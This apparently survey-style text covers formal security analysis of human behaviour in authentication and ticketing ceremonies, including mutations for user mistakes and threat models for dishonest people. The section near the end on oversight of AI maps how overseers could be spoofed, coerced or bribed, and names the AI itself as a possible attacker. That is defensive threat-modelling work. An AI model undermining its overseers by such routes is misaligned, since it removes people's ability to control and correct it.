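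The attack does not require breaking into the phone or the computer, and Paier and colleagues carried it out on one of their own accounts. Typing a PIN takes more effort than pressing an OK button, but the user knows both responses beforehand, so neither shows which request they have seen. ICompare would not help, because the notification contains nothing that identifies the device or the session. The identity card's QR-code method withstands this attack because the user scans a code from their own computer screen, which ties the approval to the login they can see. Paier and colleagues propose a small change that would bring the notification method up to the same standard.

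### Six phone protocols compared

Basin and colleagues then compared MP-Auth with five other protocols in which a phone helps someone log in from a compromised computer. In Cronto, the computer displays an encrypted picture, the phone scans it, and the person copies the resulting one-time password to the computer. In Google 2-Step and one-time passwords by text message (OTP over SMS), the person also copies a code from the phone. In Phoolproof, the person picks the server from a list on the phone, which then signs a challenge from the server. Sound-Proof compares background noise to check whether the phone and the computer are in the same room, and the person only has to enter their usual password.

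Most of these protocols only handle logins. Basin and colleagues added an instruction m to them, because a successful login does not show who sends the commands that follow. The user may walk away and someone else may use the computer, which is why many websites ask for the old password before accepting a new one. A compromised computer can also send commands by itself.

| Protocol | Entity authentication: infallible | Entity authentication: untrained | Message authentication: infallible | Message authentication: untrained |
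|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronto | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; yes with ICompare |
| Google 2-Step | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; yes with ICompare |
| OTP over SMS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; yes with ICompare |
| MP-Auth with OK button | Yes | No; yes with NoTellExcept | Yes | No, under any combination of the guidelines |
| MP-Auth with fresh code | Yes | No; yes with NoTellExcept | Yes | No; yes with ICompare |
| Phoolproof | No | No | Yes | Yes |
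| Sound-Proof | No | No | No | No |

The three protocols that involve copying a code do well at entity authentication, because the person has to read something new from the phone during the login. Phoolproof and Sound-Proof fail at it even with an infallible human. In Sound-Proof, the person finishes before the server starts. In Phoolproof, the adversary can record the password when the person types it on the compromised computer and replay it later. Both satisfy a weaker goal, device authentication, which requires that the person's phone took part recently. Device authentication is enough if people always carry their phones and nobody else can use them.

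Sound-Proof cannot authenticate messages because the phone never exchanges anything with the person. This follows from the earlier results on which links a protocol needs.

Phoolproof is the only one of these protocols that authenticates messages from an untrained human, because the person enters the message m on the phone itself. The phone signs m together with the server's challenge, and the adversary cannot forge the signature, so the person never needs to check anything. In the other protocols, the person types m on the compromised computer, which can replace it with m′, and only the person can notice the substitution, by looking at the phone.

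An earlier comparison by Joseph Bonneau and colleagues rated Cronto and Phoolproof equal in every security category. The difference appears only when the analyst allows for people who don't check.

The identity-card study supports the same conclusion. To represent phishing, Paier and colleagues assumed a user who does not compare a web address with the correct one. Under this assumption, all four login methods that involve a phone fail, but the method that uses a card reader attached to the computer does not.

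An AI agent's reviewer would be hard to protect in the same way, because entering every action by hand on a trusted device would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

### What it means that the person sent it

Phoolproof's success with untrained humans sounds like protection against almost any trick. The definition of message authentication promises much less:

`Commit(S, H, m) at point k ⇒ there is an earlier Send(H, l, P, ⟨t′, m′⟩), where H can pick out m from m′`

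`Commit(S, H, m)` is the point at which the server accepts m as H's message. The formula requires only that H sent m at some earlier time, however long ago, to any recipient and over any channel.

Suppose a caller claiming to work for the bank tells H to move money to a "safe" account and reads out the number. The third untrained-human rule allows H to receive the instruction, and the second allows H to type it into the phone. The phone signs it and the server accepts it. H did send m, so message authentication holds and Tamarin reports no attack. The server can verify that the instruction came from H, but not who came up with it.

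Entity authentication is an equally weak guarantee. It requires only that H has done something recently, so it holds even if an attacker starts a login in H's name and H reads the code aloud over the phone.

A stronger property would require that H had m in mind at the start or made it up independently. Phoolproof does not guarantee this for an untrained human, as the phone call shows, but it seems to for a person who obeys NoGet(H, 'm') and so never takes payment details from anybody. H then has only the instructions they started with or invented, and Phoolproof still runs because its script never requires the person to receive anything. This conclusion was deduced by hand from the rules, without a Tamarin proof. The guideline is also unworkable in practice, since people who pay invoices nearly always get the account number from someone else.

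The same gap separates agreement from intent in the approval procedure. A protocol can establish what a person sent or approved, and a trusted device can make the evidence very strong. Whether the person was right to do so depends on what happened before the protocol began or in conversations it does not cover.

### How much the guarantees are worth

Modelling people as untrained humans is attractive because it requires no data about them, so the analyst does not have to wait for the psychological research that Ellison called for. A proof with an untrained human covers every behaviour the model can express, including responses to tricks that nobody has invented yet, so it remains valid as attackers become more persuasive. However, few interesting goals can be proved this way, and those that can may be as modest as Phoolproof's.

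Guidelines restore some of what is lost when people follow no rules, but they bring back the assumption that the rule-based human never misapplies a guideline. Basin and colleagues point out that psychological models do not assume this, because real people sometimes apply the right rule in the wrong situation or overlook the cue that should have triggered it. The tags simplify the model further, since a person who knows a password always recognizes it as one and never mistakes it for a harmless reference number.

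Some guidelines are harder to follow than others. Keeping a password to one device is a habit that a person can follow without much thought. ICompare requires a person to check a display against their intentions, which takes attention every time, even after a hundred checks in which everything matched. The introduction to the 2016 paper cites laboratory studies of a similar task, in which people failed to recognize phishing websites even when the experimenters had told them to look for them. A protocol gets the same "yes" in the table under either guideline, but it would be a mistake to treat the two as equally safe.

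The method also does not measure how likely an error is. A single bad run counts as a failure, whether the user has to recite a password to a stranger or merely press OK without reading, so the analyst has to look at the attack trace and judge how plausible the person's behaviour is. The method does not show which guidelines are worth teaching either. Basin and colleagues say researchers would first need criteria for comparing them.

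Sempreboni and Viganò object that the model covers only cases with an active attacker, and so misses harm that people cause by themselves. This seems slightly too strong, as an untrained human can make unprompted mistakes. But the machines in the model follow only their specified steps, and wait if a person does something unexpected. A real ticket gate or login page may well respond to the unexpected input, and sometimes that response causes the damage. The untrained human is therefore a worst case only for the human side of the procedure.

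*Six Characters in Search of a Security Problem*, by Martimiano and Martina, describes the person in more detail. It proposes reusable characters for ceremonies, including the careless, the fearful and the busy user. A designer deciding what to change might find these more helpful than a guideline, since a busy person needs a shorter procedure and a fearful one needs reassurance. However, the characters are not yet detailed enough to support proofs like those Tamarin produced for MP-Auth. *An Extensive Formal Analysis of Multi-factor Authentication Protocols* is closer to the 2016 approach. Its threat model includes people who omit some actions and fall for phishing, as well as several kinds of malware on their computers.

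Basin and colleagues doubt that many people are purely rule-based or purely skilled. A regular user of a bank's website knows most of the steps, occasionally forgets one, and has a few firm habits about passwords. Modelling that person would mean combining guidelines with specified slips, which greatly increases the number of runs Tamarin has to consider.

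## Modelling people who know the procedure and slip

People who use a procedure every day usually know its steps, but they still make mistakes. An employee who has checked a payment display hundreds of times can forget to check it once because a colleague asks a question. Basin and colleagues would model this employee as a skilled human, which means starting with an infallible person and adding particular mistakes to find out which ones break a goal. Their 2016 paper only sketches this approach.

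### Why experienced people slip

According to James Reason, people doing something familiar follow detailed patterns that have worked before, with little conscious attention. This makes them prone to slips, in which the plan is right but the execution goes wrong. Skilled-human models deal mainly with slips rather than errors in the plan itself, which Reason treated separately. A reviewer who means to reject an action but clicks "approve" has slipped, whereas one who mistakes a harmful action for a safe one has a bad plan and may carry it out flawlessly.

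In *Human Error in Information Security*, Williams, Hodgetts and colleagues connect slips to interruptions and to switching between subtasks, both of which disrupt the flow of work. The design of a task can also cause slips. Customers at a cash machine sometimes take the money and leave their card behind, because they came for money and the task feels finished once they have it. Paul Curzon and Ann Blandford studied this "post-completion error" in work that *A Note on Formal User Modelling in User Interface Design* summarizes. A machine that returns the card before the money avoids the error without relying on customers to be more careful.

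A cognitive model can predict an error like this from the way people pursue goals, so the analyst does not have to think of it beforehand. *Justifying Usability Design Rules Based on a Formal Cognitive Model* (Curzon and Blandford, 2005) uses such a model to better justify design rules, which are often ad hoc. *Modelling and analysing cognitive causes of security breaches* (Rukšėnas, Curzon and Blandford, 2008) extends the work to security by adding intruders who only observe and intruders who take an active part. It uses small examples to show that the framework can detect leaks of confidential information that arise from poor design combined with ordinary features of human thinking. The framework can also identify designs that are more vulnerable to an intruder who exploits those features.

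As Basin and colleagues point out, this work covers one person, one system and one adversary, but not communication protocols. More recently, Houser and Bolton (2024) combined models of what users believe about a digital tool with model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states, to look for security risks. Analyses of this kind can explain why somebody would make a particular error, but the analyst first needs a theory of how people think. Sempreboni and Viganò took a simpler approach, listing a few ways a person can depart from a script and having a program try them all.

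### Skip, replace, add and disorder

A mutation is a systematic change to a person's role script that represents a mistake. Sempreboni and Viganò defined three, called skip, replace and add, and Quamara and Viganò later added disorder. Suppose a script consists of actions a, b, c and d. In the table, a star marks a changed message, and a prime marks an action that may change because of the mistake.

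| Mutation | What the person does | Actions after the mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Leaves out one or more actions | a, c′, d′ |
| Replace | Sends a different message from the one the script requires | a, b*, c′, d′ |
| Add | Sends an extra message, or sends one twice | a, b, c, d alongside a, b*, c′, d′ |
| Disorder | Swaps two actions | a, c′, b′, d′ |

Skipping a step can change a person's later actions because they might miss information they need afterwards. Someone who forgets to send a message might still notice a reply, or might miss both. X-Men, the tool that Sempreboni and Viganò built, treats these as different mistakes. It has five versions of skip, depending on which neighbouring messages the person fails to send or receive.

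Replace needs a limit, because a person can combine even a few known facts into infinitely many messages. Sempreboni and Viganò allow two kinds of substitute: a part of the original message, or something of the same type that the person already knows. A train passenger can therefore present the wrong payment card but not a random number. Programs that analyse attackers handle a similar problem by ignoring messages that no honest party would answer. X-Men cannot do this, because it rewrites the honest parties so that they do answer.

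### What the other party does next

The Oyster card shows why the other parties' scripts have to change. Sempreboni and Viganò describe a train journey in four messages:

| Step | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passenger | Entrance gate | Card number |
| 2 | Entrance gate | Passenger | Card number, gate's identifier |
| 3 | Passenger | Exit gate | Card number, balance, entrance gate's identifier |
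| 4 | Exit gate | Passenger | Card number, new balance, "finish" |

They wrote this from their own experience as passengers, without consulting Transport for London (TfL), which runs the system.

Now suppose the passenger forgets to touch in. The modelled exit gate waits for a card that carries an entrance gate's identifier. This card has none, so the gate never replies, the run stops, and no goal fails. The real gate does reply, and TfL charges the passenger a penalty fare. Sempreboni and Viganò suspect that developers often add such responses after watching users go wrong, in which case the original specification omits them.

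X-Men therefore produces a matching mutation, a change to another party's script that lets that party respond to the person's mistake. If the person skips a message, the tool deletes the step in which the other party would have received it. It then works out what that party still knows and generates every reply in the expected format that the party could build from this knowledge. If the reply goes to a third party, X-Men adjusts that party's script too, and continues in this way to the end of the ceremony. Some mistakes need no matching. For example, a gate with no record of the passenger's earlier card can accept a different one without a change to its script.

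The analyst gives X-Men a Tamarin file and selects a mutation or a combination of them. X-Men separates the parties' rules from the goals and channel rules, changes the parties' rules, and reassembles everything into a set of complete models. The analyst then runs each model through Tamarin. For the Oyster card, Tamarin also checked that the correct journey was still possible in each model, in case the changes had broken the ceremony.

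### Three ways to overpay for a train journey

Sempreboni and Viganò gave the Oyster ceremony three goals, and Tamarin found a failure of each:

| Goal | Run that breaks it | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger touches in and out | The passenger touches out without having touched in | Staff have left the gates open at rush hour, or a reader is broken |
| The passenger uses one card throughout | The passenger touches in with one card and out with another | The passenger pays with a phone and then a watch, which have different account numbers |
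| The passenger does not touch in and out with two cards | The gates process two journeys at once | The passenger holds a wallet with several cards against the reader |

In the model, which contains no attacker, passengers lose money because they make a mistake and the gates respond to it. When the paper appeared in 2020, the maximum fare for an incomplete journey was between £8.00 and £19.80, depending on the journey.

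TfL already knew about these problems and had put up posters about them, so the study shows that a program can find by itself what people had learned from experience. This is a reasonable first test of a method. In a longer article, Sempreboni and Viganò (2023) report three case studies and say that some of the vulnerabilities they found were previously unknown.

The Oyster results also contain a revealing gap. TfL's posters warn passengers to touch out, yet Tamarin found no failure in the two models where forgetting to touch out is the passenger's only omission. The formula for the first goal explains why. With simpler labels, it is:

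`Finished(H, card)@j ⇒ ∃ g, i: Registered(g, H)@i ∧ i < j`

The formula means that if passenger H finishes a journey, some entrance gate g must have registered H earlier. It omits touching out, although the verbal goal requires it. A passenger who touches in and then walks out through an open gate satisfies the formula and still pays the maximum fare. An analyst who trusted the "no attack" result would miss forgetting to touch out, one of the most familiar Oyster mistakes.

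The other case study in the 2020 paper, on single sign-on, does include an attacker. In single sign-on, an identity provider vouches for a user to other websites by signing a statement. Google's implementation used a shorter statement than the specification required, to speed up signing, and a malicious website could reuse it to pose as the user. Sempreboni and Viganò modelled the identity provider as a human who might sign the wrong thing. The replace mutation generated 232 models, including one with the shortened statement, and Tamarin found the known attack. No person was signing these statements at Google, so the "human error" in the model represents a programmer's shortcut. Mutations can evidently represent some gaps between a specification and its implementation, as well as users' mistakes.

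### The receptionist kiosk

Building access is a natural subject for this method. Edstrøm, Gjøsteen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Honest Users Make Honest Mistakes* that people are often responsible for critical security steps in electronic identification. Quamara and Viganò's kiosk is meant to welcome visitors to an office building and let in those with appointments. It has an avatar connected to a chatbot that runs on a large language model.

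A visit begins when an employee, the host, books it through a web application. The guest receives a booking QR code by email and shows it to the kiosk's camera on arrival. The kiosk then emails the guest a verification link. When the guest clicks it, the kiosk receives the link together with the place and time of the meeting. The link is a second check that the person at the kiosk is the one the host invited. The kiosk then confirms the booking and contacts the host by video call or text message to ask for consent. Finally, it activates a code that opens the turnstiles and that the guest can reuse while it remains valid.

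The formal model covers only part of this. It has two parties, the guest and the kiosk, who exchange four messages: the booking code, the link, the guest's confirmation and the access code. It leaves out the host's consent, the step most like human approval of an AI agent's action. It also leaves out the language model, so the study tests an ordinary login-style procedure that runs on an AI product. The model assumes that every channel is secure, that there is no attacker and that the kiosk has no faults.

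The three security goals are:

1. The guest can obtain an access code only through the verification link.
2. The access code corresponds to a valid booking.
3. The guest cannot use two different booking codes to enter the building.

Quamara and Viganò report results for twelve mutated models. Their summary table and their written discussion disagree about six of them:

| The guest's mistake | Mutation | Models | Goals that fail, according to the table | Goals that fail, according to the text |
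|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one or more steps | Skip | 8 | Goal 1 in five models; goal 2 in one of those five | None |
| Shows the code for another booking | Replace | 1 | 1 and 2 | None |
| Clicks the link for another booking | Replace | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 or 2, depending on the booking system |
| Scans the booking code again instead of clicking the link | Disorder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows two booking codes | Add | 1 | 3 | 3 |

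The table and the text describe the last three mistakes in the same way. A guest with several appointments might click a link from an earlier or later one, and the kiosk then issues an access code for the wrong meeting. If the booking system detects the error, the guest can't get in with that code; otherwise the system may wrongly authenticate the guest. A guest who scans the booking code again, perhaps because the email has not arrived, receives another link, and the kiosk continues even though the steps are out of order. Someone might also use two booking codes, by mistake or deliberately, and start two parallel runs, so that the kiosk authenticates the same guest twice.

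According to the text, the ceremony remains incomplete in the eight skip models, so the goals are not violated, but the table lists five failures that Tamarin found in these models. The text's reasoning holds if the kiosk follows its original script, because all three goals concern runs that finish, and a kiosk that waits forever for a missing message satisfies them trivially. A goal can fail only if the kiosk issues an access code despite the missing step, which a matching mutation could make it do. Perhaps the table describes kiosks with matching mutations and the text describes the kiosk as specified, but the paper does not state this.

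To rule out trivial successes, Basin and colleagues accept a security result only if the protocol can also finish a run in which it achieves its purpose. The Oyster results include a similar check for every model in the table, but the kiosk table does not include one.

The text also gives a reason why Tamarin would find nothing when a guest shows the code for another booking. The wrong code replaces the right one throughout the run, so no messages conflict. In the Oyster study, a passenger who uses a different card for the whole journey breaks no goal for the same reason, and no harm results. The mistake at the kiosk matters more, because the kiosk could authenticate the guest based on the wrong booking. Quamara and Viganò call this a vulnerability even though they report in the text that Tamarin did not detect it. They suggest that the kiosk compare the current time with the appointment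 time, and this seems worth doing whichever account is right.

Even the results on which the table and the text agree need some care. The printed formula for the first goal requires only that the kiosk sent the guest a verification link at some point before the guest received an access code. The kiosk has already sent a link in both the wrong-link and repeated-scan runs, so a check by hand suggests that neither run, as described, breaks the formula, although both arguably break the goal as worded. The run with two booking codes is the best-supported finding, because the formula for the third goal directly forbids it. The other two are plausible faults that should be tested on a real kiosk. Settling the remaining questions would require running the twelve models again and examining the traces.

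### When a failure is a false alarm

The mutation method's main advantage over the untrained human is that it also changes the machines, so the analyst can see what harm a machine's response to a mistake might do. The modelled response may be wrong, though, because X-Men generates replies that the other party could give, whether or not any real system gives them. A matching mutation might produce an exit gate that opens for a card with no entry record, when the real gate stays shut and calls for staff. Tamarin's attack trace would then be valid for the mutated model but would not apply to the railway. Sempreboni and Viganò acknowledge that some attacks will be false alarms like this. They suggest asking the designers whether the mutated script makes sense and using the trace to test the real system.

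The analyst can easily test this on an Oyster card by touching out without touching in and checking the bill. The kiosk had not yet been deployed when Quamara and Viganò wrote their paper. Before a system exists, a trace is perhaps most useful for raising questions with its designers, such as what the kiosk should do if someone scans the same code twice. Sempreboni and Viganò prefer preventing mistakes to dealing with the consequences. For instance, designers could program gates to warn passengers who present the wrong card. They recognize that prevention may be impossible once the equipment is in place.

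X-Men can also miss attacks. The real system may respond in a way that X-Men did not generate, so finding no attack in the mutated models does not prove that the implementation is safe.

The responding party can also be a person, as in surgery. *A Formal Approach For Modelling And Analysing Surgical Procedures* (Sandu, Borgo and colleagues, 2024) applies mutations to two stages of a prostate operation, using the model checker UPPAAL instead of Tamarin. In the cutting stage, the surgeon asks a nurse for clips, the nurse passes them to an assistant, and the assistant applies them and tells the surgeon, who then cuts. One goal is that the surgeon never cuts before the assistant has applied the clips, since the patient could otherwise bleed internally. The role scripts include physical actions as well as messages, and everyone on the team is honest.

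If the assistant forgets the clips, the outcome depends on whether the surgeon waits for confirmation or assumes all is well. An analyst can read a machine's code to see how it would respond, but has no equivalent source for the surgeon. A matching mutation in which the surgeon goes ahead is therefore a guess about human behaviour, which the hospital would need to check through observation or a simulation exercise. The same would be true of an oversight procedure in which one reviewer relies on another to have read the evidence.

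Sandu and colleagues also think mutations could help improve procedures. A surgical team could check whether a different order of steps breaks a safety goal before trying it on a patient. Some changes might be both safe and faster.

Any proof about a skilled human covers only the mistakes the analyst has listed. Quamara and Viganò's four mutations do not include delay, so their kiosk models cannot represent a guest who clicks an expired link. Quamara and Viganò plan to add mutations for timing, but a longer list produces more models to check. The add mutation alone produced 92 models of the four-message Oyster ceremony, and combinations of mistakes produce more. Sempreboni and Viganò hope to reduce the number by identifying models that are really the same.

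The method also treats all mutations alike, however improbable. Quamara and Viganò consider it an advantage that they need no data about how often people err, and it is an advantage for finding possible failures. But a designer with ninety traces has to decide which to investigate first. Cognitive models could help by identifying the steps that people are likely to forget because they have already achieved their goal.

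## Modelling people who work against the procedure

A reviewer may approve the deletion of a company's database because they clicked the wrong button, because someone sent them a message falsely claiming it was a test copy, or because they resent the company and want the data gone. The approval procedure produces the same trace in all three cases.

These causes call for different remedies. A person who makes a mistake would welcome a warning, so a clearer screen or a better order of steps may help. A deceived person also means well, but someone has deliberately given them false information, so they need a reliable way to check it. A dishonest person understands the procedure and breaks it for their own ends, so warnings and trusted displays won't stop them. A coerced reviewer also knowingly approves a wrong action, but does so under threat and might raise the alarm if they could do so safely.

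An untrained human can already approve harmful actions out of spite. But the 2016 model by Basin and colleagues only lets people send, receive and make up values, so nobody in it can forge a paper voucher. Its goals also protect the user from an attacker, so message authentication holds even when a customer makes a fraudulent payment. If the user may be dishonest, the analyst needs goals that protect someone else from the user.

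### A chart of who might misbehave

Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues (2019), in *What Are the Threats?*, argue that analysts usually choose reasonable threats but not systematically, so they miss combinations. For example, a bug in a website might do harm only if an outsider tricks a user into taking an unusual series of steps. To find this attack, the analyst has to allow for a faulty website, a misbehaving user and a deceptive outsider at the same time, even though they are not working together.

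The method starts by labelling actions:

| Party | Possible labels for an action |
|---|---|
| Technical system | Normal; bug (an unintended fault); malicious (a deliberate departure) |
| Human | Normal; error (an unintended departure); choice (a deliberate departure for somebody's profit) |
| Outside attacker | Malicious (a technical action); choice (a human action) |

Each party then gets a label for the kinds of departure it may make in addition to its normal actions. A human's label can be normal, error, choice, or both error and choice, and a technical system also has four possible labels. The chart has a line for every combination of labels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 lines for a ceremony with one human and two technical systems. MP-Auth, the login protocol with a separate phone, has one human, three technical systems and an attacker with two possible labels, so its chart has 4⁴ × 2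 = 512 lines.

"Choice" covers both dishonest people and deceived people, because the profit may go to the person or to an attacker who fooled them. The chart therefore separates people who make mistakes from everyone else, but it doesn't distinguish dishonest people from deceived ones. The analyst has to guess from the other columns whether anybody could have deceived the person.

Filling in the chart also takes judgement. Sempreboni and colleagues classify the computer in Basin and colleagues' 2016 analysis of MP-Auth as normal, and list a malicious computer with a misbehaving user as a neglected case. But Basin and colleagues let the adversary control the computer, so they had arguably already covered that case.

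### The Danish season ticket

The chart was more useful for the Mobilpendlerkort, a phone app that holds season tickets for Danish trains, buses and metros. In *Free Rides in Denmark*, Giustolisi (2017) had worked out the inspection procedure by watching guards, questioning them and checking the result with DSB, the train operator. The guard looks at the app's main screen, which shows the passenger's name, the dates, the travel zones and an animated watermark, and may ask for identification. A second screen has a digitally signed barcode, and the guard's scanner shows a green light if the signature is valid.

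Giustolisi compared the barcodes of two tickets and found that the signed data did not include the passenger's name. A fake main screen with a genuine barcode could therefore pass even a full inspection, and several people could share one subscription.

The ceremony has a passenger, an inspector, a phone, a scanner, a server and an outsider, so its chart has 4⁵ × 2 = 2,048 lines. (This total assumes that the outsider always misbehaves. Adding the lines without an outsider would bring it to 3,072.) Sempreboni and colleagues picked out three cases:

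| Case | Passenger | Phone | Inspector | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake screen, no scan | Choice | Malicious | Choice | None |
| Shared barcode | Choice | Malicious | Normal | Choice |
| Stolen barcode | Normal | Malicious | Normal | Malicious |

The scanner and the server are normal throughout. Giustolisi's study covered the first two cases, but nobody had examined the stolen barcode, where both people are honest. Sempreboni and colleagues modelled it in Tamarin, replacing the usual Dolev-Yao adversary with rules for a phone and an outsider that misbehave in specific ways. The goal was:

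`OK(h₁, s)@i ∧ OK(h₂, s)@j ∧ i < j ⇒ h₁ = h₂`

The goal is that if inspectors accept a ticket with serial number s twice, the same passenger presented it both times. Tamarin found a run that violates this goal. One passenger's phone leaks the barcode to the outsider, who sends it to a second passenger's phone. That phone then displays the barcode beside the second passenger's own details.

The missing name was already known, so the chart mainly revealed a new victim, a passenger who has paid for a ticket and does not know that somebody else is using it. Sempreboni and colleagues suggest that later analysis could expose the fake tickets and lead to legal action against the holder, who here is an honest customer. An investigator who had considered only passengers who cheat would probably blame the wrong person.

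The label "choice" seems harsh for the inspector who skips the scan, since according to Giustolisi, guards on the metro and buses had no scanners. Sempreboni and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are coarse. A reviewer who approves requests unread to finish work early would be equally hard to classify.

Giustolisi proposed putting the passenger's details in the signed barcode. Guards would scan the barcode first, then compare the details on the scanner with the passenger's identification. A check by hand suggests that this would also stop the stolen barcode from working, since the scanner would show another customer's name, but only if the guard makes the comparison. Kickbusch (2017), in *Prisvindende forskningsartikel afslører sikkerhedsbrister i DOT’s Mobilpendlerkort*, reported that the operators had updated the app, though it was not known whether inspections had become more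 secure.

### Talking, giving and forging

A label such as "choice" tells the analyst that a person may misbehave, but not what the person can do. Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann, in *Modelling Human Threats in Socio-Technical Systems*, a study that appeared in a journal in 2022, define four specific threats. In simplified notation, they are:

| Threat | What the person does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
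| Chatty | Tells others what they know | `Knows(P, info(o)) → Knows(Q, info(o))` |
| Cocky | Gives away objects or receipts | `Has(P, o) → Has(Q, o)` |
| Receipt forger | Prints a receipt from known information | `Knows(P, info(o)) → Has(P, receipt(o))` |
| Object forger | Builds an object from known information | `Knows(P, info(o)) → Has(P, o)` |

P and Q are people and o is an object, such as a bottle. The rules distinguish knowing something from having it, so a person who gives away a bottle no longer has it. Everyone can also act honestly, and people can help one another cheat without first agreeing on a plan.

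Basin and colleagues began with a person who might do anything and took behaviours away, whereas this method begins with an honest person and adds threats. It usually leaves out motives, so the same rule covers a chatty person who is boastful, deceived or bribed. Bella and colleagues point out, however, that forging a receipt is hard to do by accident.

Researchers tested the method on the deposit schemes in Danish supermarkets. A customer puts empty containers into a machine, which prints a voucher, and a cashier exchanges the voucher for money. No specification was public, so they pieced the procedure together from patents, observation and a collection of vouchers. At Kvickly and Coop, vouchers of the same value from the same shop had the same barcode number. At Netto, the machine gave each voucher the next number in a sequence.

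They then used Tamarin to check five goals. The table shows the largest combinations of threats under which each goal still holds, using Ch for chatty, Co for cocky, RF for receipt forger and OF for object forger.

| The cashier pays only if… | Kvickly and Coop | Netto |
|---|---|---|
| A machine printed a matching voucher | Ch+Co+OF; RF+OF | All four |
| Somebody returned a matching container | Ch+Co+OF; RF+OF | All four |
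| The same customer returned it | Ch+OF; RF+OF | Ch+OF; RF+OF |
| Somebody bought a matching container | Ch+Co; RF+OF | Ch+Co+RF; RF+OF |
| The same customer bought it | Ch; RF+OF | Ch; RF+OF |

At Kvickly and Coop, one chatty customer and one receipt forger are enough to break the first goal, because the forger can print as many vouchers as they like once they know the number. Netto's numbering prevents this, but an object forger can still copy a container that another customer describes and collect a deposit that nobody paid.

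The table also suggests that forgers are harmless if nobody talks to them or gives them anything. This seems to conflict with the printed rules, which let anyone examine an object they own. An object forger could buy one bottle, study it, build a copy and return both. Perhaps the Tamarin files limit forgers to information from other people. If not, the results in the last two rows need to be rechecked.

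Bella and colleagues also designed a scheme that meets all five goals against all four threats. The shop sends a digital receipt to the customer's account, and the machine refunds the customer directly after checking the receipt and the customer's identity. The refund involves no voucher or cashier, so nobody can forge the one or deceive the other. But the scheme lets the machines track what people drink, and it relies more on software that the analysis assumes to be faultless.

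### Sixteen combinations or 256

Each of the four threats can be present or absent, so one person has 2⁴ = 16 combinations, from none (an honest person) to all four. Two people have 16 × 16 = 256. If their roles are identical, it doesn't matter which person has which combination, so only 136 distinct cases remain. With five goals, checking each goal in every case would take 80 Tamarin runs for one person and 1,280 for two people with different roles.

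Bella and colleagues keep the number at 16 by making each threat available to everybody. A goal that holds when everyone can forge receipts also holds when only one person can. But when a goal fails, the analyst cannot tell from the combination alone whose misbehaviour caused the failure. In an oversight procedure, a reviewer who leaks information may be far more dangerous than a requester who does.

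The 16 combinations form a lattice, a diagram with the honest person at the bottom, all four threats at the top, and a line wherever adding one threat turns one combination into another. To check a point in the lattice, the analyst adds its threat rules to the model and runs Tamarin on the goal. The result often settles other points too. If C′ contains every threat in C, then:

`traces(C) ⊆ traces(C′)`

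Each threat adds possible runs and removes none, so a goal that holds under C′ also holds under C, as in the ranking of fallible people. This property is called monotonicity.

Bella and colleagues start in the middle of the lattice. Suppose the analyst first tests chatty and cocky together. If the goal holds, it also holds for chatty alone, cocky alone and the honest person. If it fails, it fails for the three larger combinations that contain both threats. Either way, one run settles four of the 16 points. Starting with all four threats would settle all 16 points if the goal held, but only one if it failed.

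For the first goal at Kvickly and Coop, four well-chosen runs would be enough:

| Combination tested | Result | New points settled |
|---|---|---|
| Ch+Co+OF | Holds | 8 |
| RF+OF | Holds | 2 |
| Ch+RF | Fails | 4 |
| Co+RF | Fails | 2 |

An analyst will rarely guess these in advance. With four threats, if every pair were safe and every set of three unsafe, the analyst would have to test all six pairs and all four triples, which takes ten runs. With two people and eight threats, if every set of four were safe and every set of five unsafe, it would take 126 runs. Pruning saves a lot of work, but the number of runs can still grow quickly as the analyst adds threats.

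Pruning also fails if the analyst models a threat as replacing honest behaviour instead of adding to it, as a mutation can when it removes a step from a script. It should work on the 2019 chart if each label only adds behaviour, because a party's four labels amount to two threats that may each be present or absent. Sempreboni and colleagues left the size of their chart as an open problem. Software can also write the models, as Paier and colleagues and *An Extensive Formal Analysis of Multi-factor Authentication Protocols* show for combinations of threats to login systems.

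### Overseers as targets

People who oversee AI may become targets because an attacker has to get past them. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats the overseers and their tools as an IT system and examines how somebody could undermine it. The attacker might be a criminal, a foreign government or the AI itself.

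They list what needs protecting. Besides the usual aims of computer security (keeping data confidential, correct and available), the list includes four conditions for effective oversight that Sarah Sterz and colleagues had proposed. Two of these, epistemic access and causal power, are much the same as the understanding and control that Gaube and colleagues require. The other two are self-control over one's own actions, and fitting intentions. The threats fall into six standard categories known as STRIDE:

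| Category | Meaning | What is at risk | Suggested defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under a false identity | Confidentiality, correctness, self-control, overseers' credentials | Training, encryption, intrusion detection |
| Tampering | Changing data or how a system behaves | Correctness, epistemic access, user data | Transparency about components, red teaming |
| Repudiation | Doing something forbidden without leaving a reliable trace | Everything except availability | Red teaming, transparency, training against coercion and bribery |
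| Information disclosure | Reading data without permission | Confidentiality, credentials, user data | Encryption |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Availability, epistemic access, causal power | Network management, intrusion detection |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one should not have | Causal power | Red teaming, transparency |

In red teaming, friendly testers imitate attackers to find weaknesses. Ditz and colleagues offer the table as a starting point for real systems and have not tested how well the defences work.

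They draw a useful distinction between coercion, which takes away an overseer's self-control, and bribery, which changes the overseer's intentions. For coercion, they recommend a procedure for reporting threats and a secure channel for whistleblowers, and for bribery, clear rules on conflicts of interest and compulsory disclosure. These measures should help people who want to do the job properly, but they seem much weaker against someone who has already taken a bribe, since that person can attend the training and declare no conflicts. The suggested defences do not include a second approver or a log that the overseer cannot alter.

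### What survives a dishonest reviewer

Suppose that H, the reviewer in the simple approval procedure, is dishonest. H may approve anything, refuse anything and tell anyone what appears on the screen, but the gateway G and its links to H remain secure. Working through the goals by hand gives:

| Goal | With one dishonest reviewer | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| G executes only what H saw and approved | Holds | Nothing further needed |
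| One approval permits one execution | Holds | Nothing further needed |
| G executes only acceptable actions | Fails | A second approver, or a later check of the record |
| Acceptable actions go ahead | Fails | Somebody else who can approve them |
| What H sees stays secret | Fails | Showing H less |

The first two goals hold because G enforces them. The third replaces the earlier intent goal, which required an action to match what H had asked for. If H asks the agent to steal customer data, stealing it satisfies that earlier goal. The analyst therefore has to define "acceptable" by some standard that H does not set, such as company policy.

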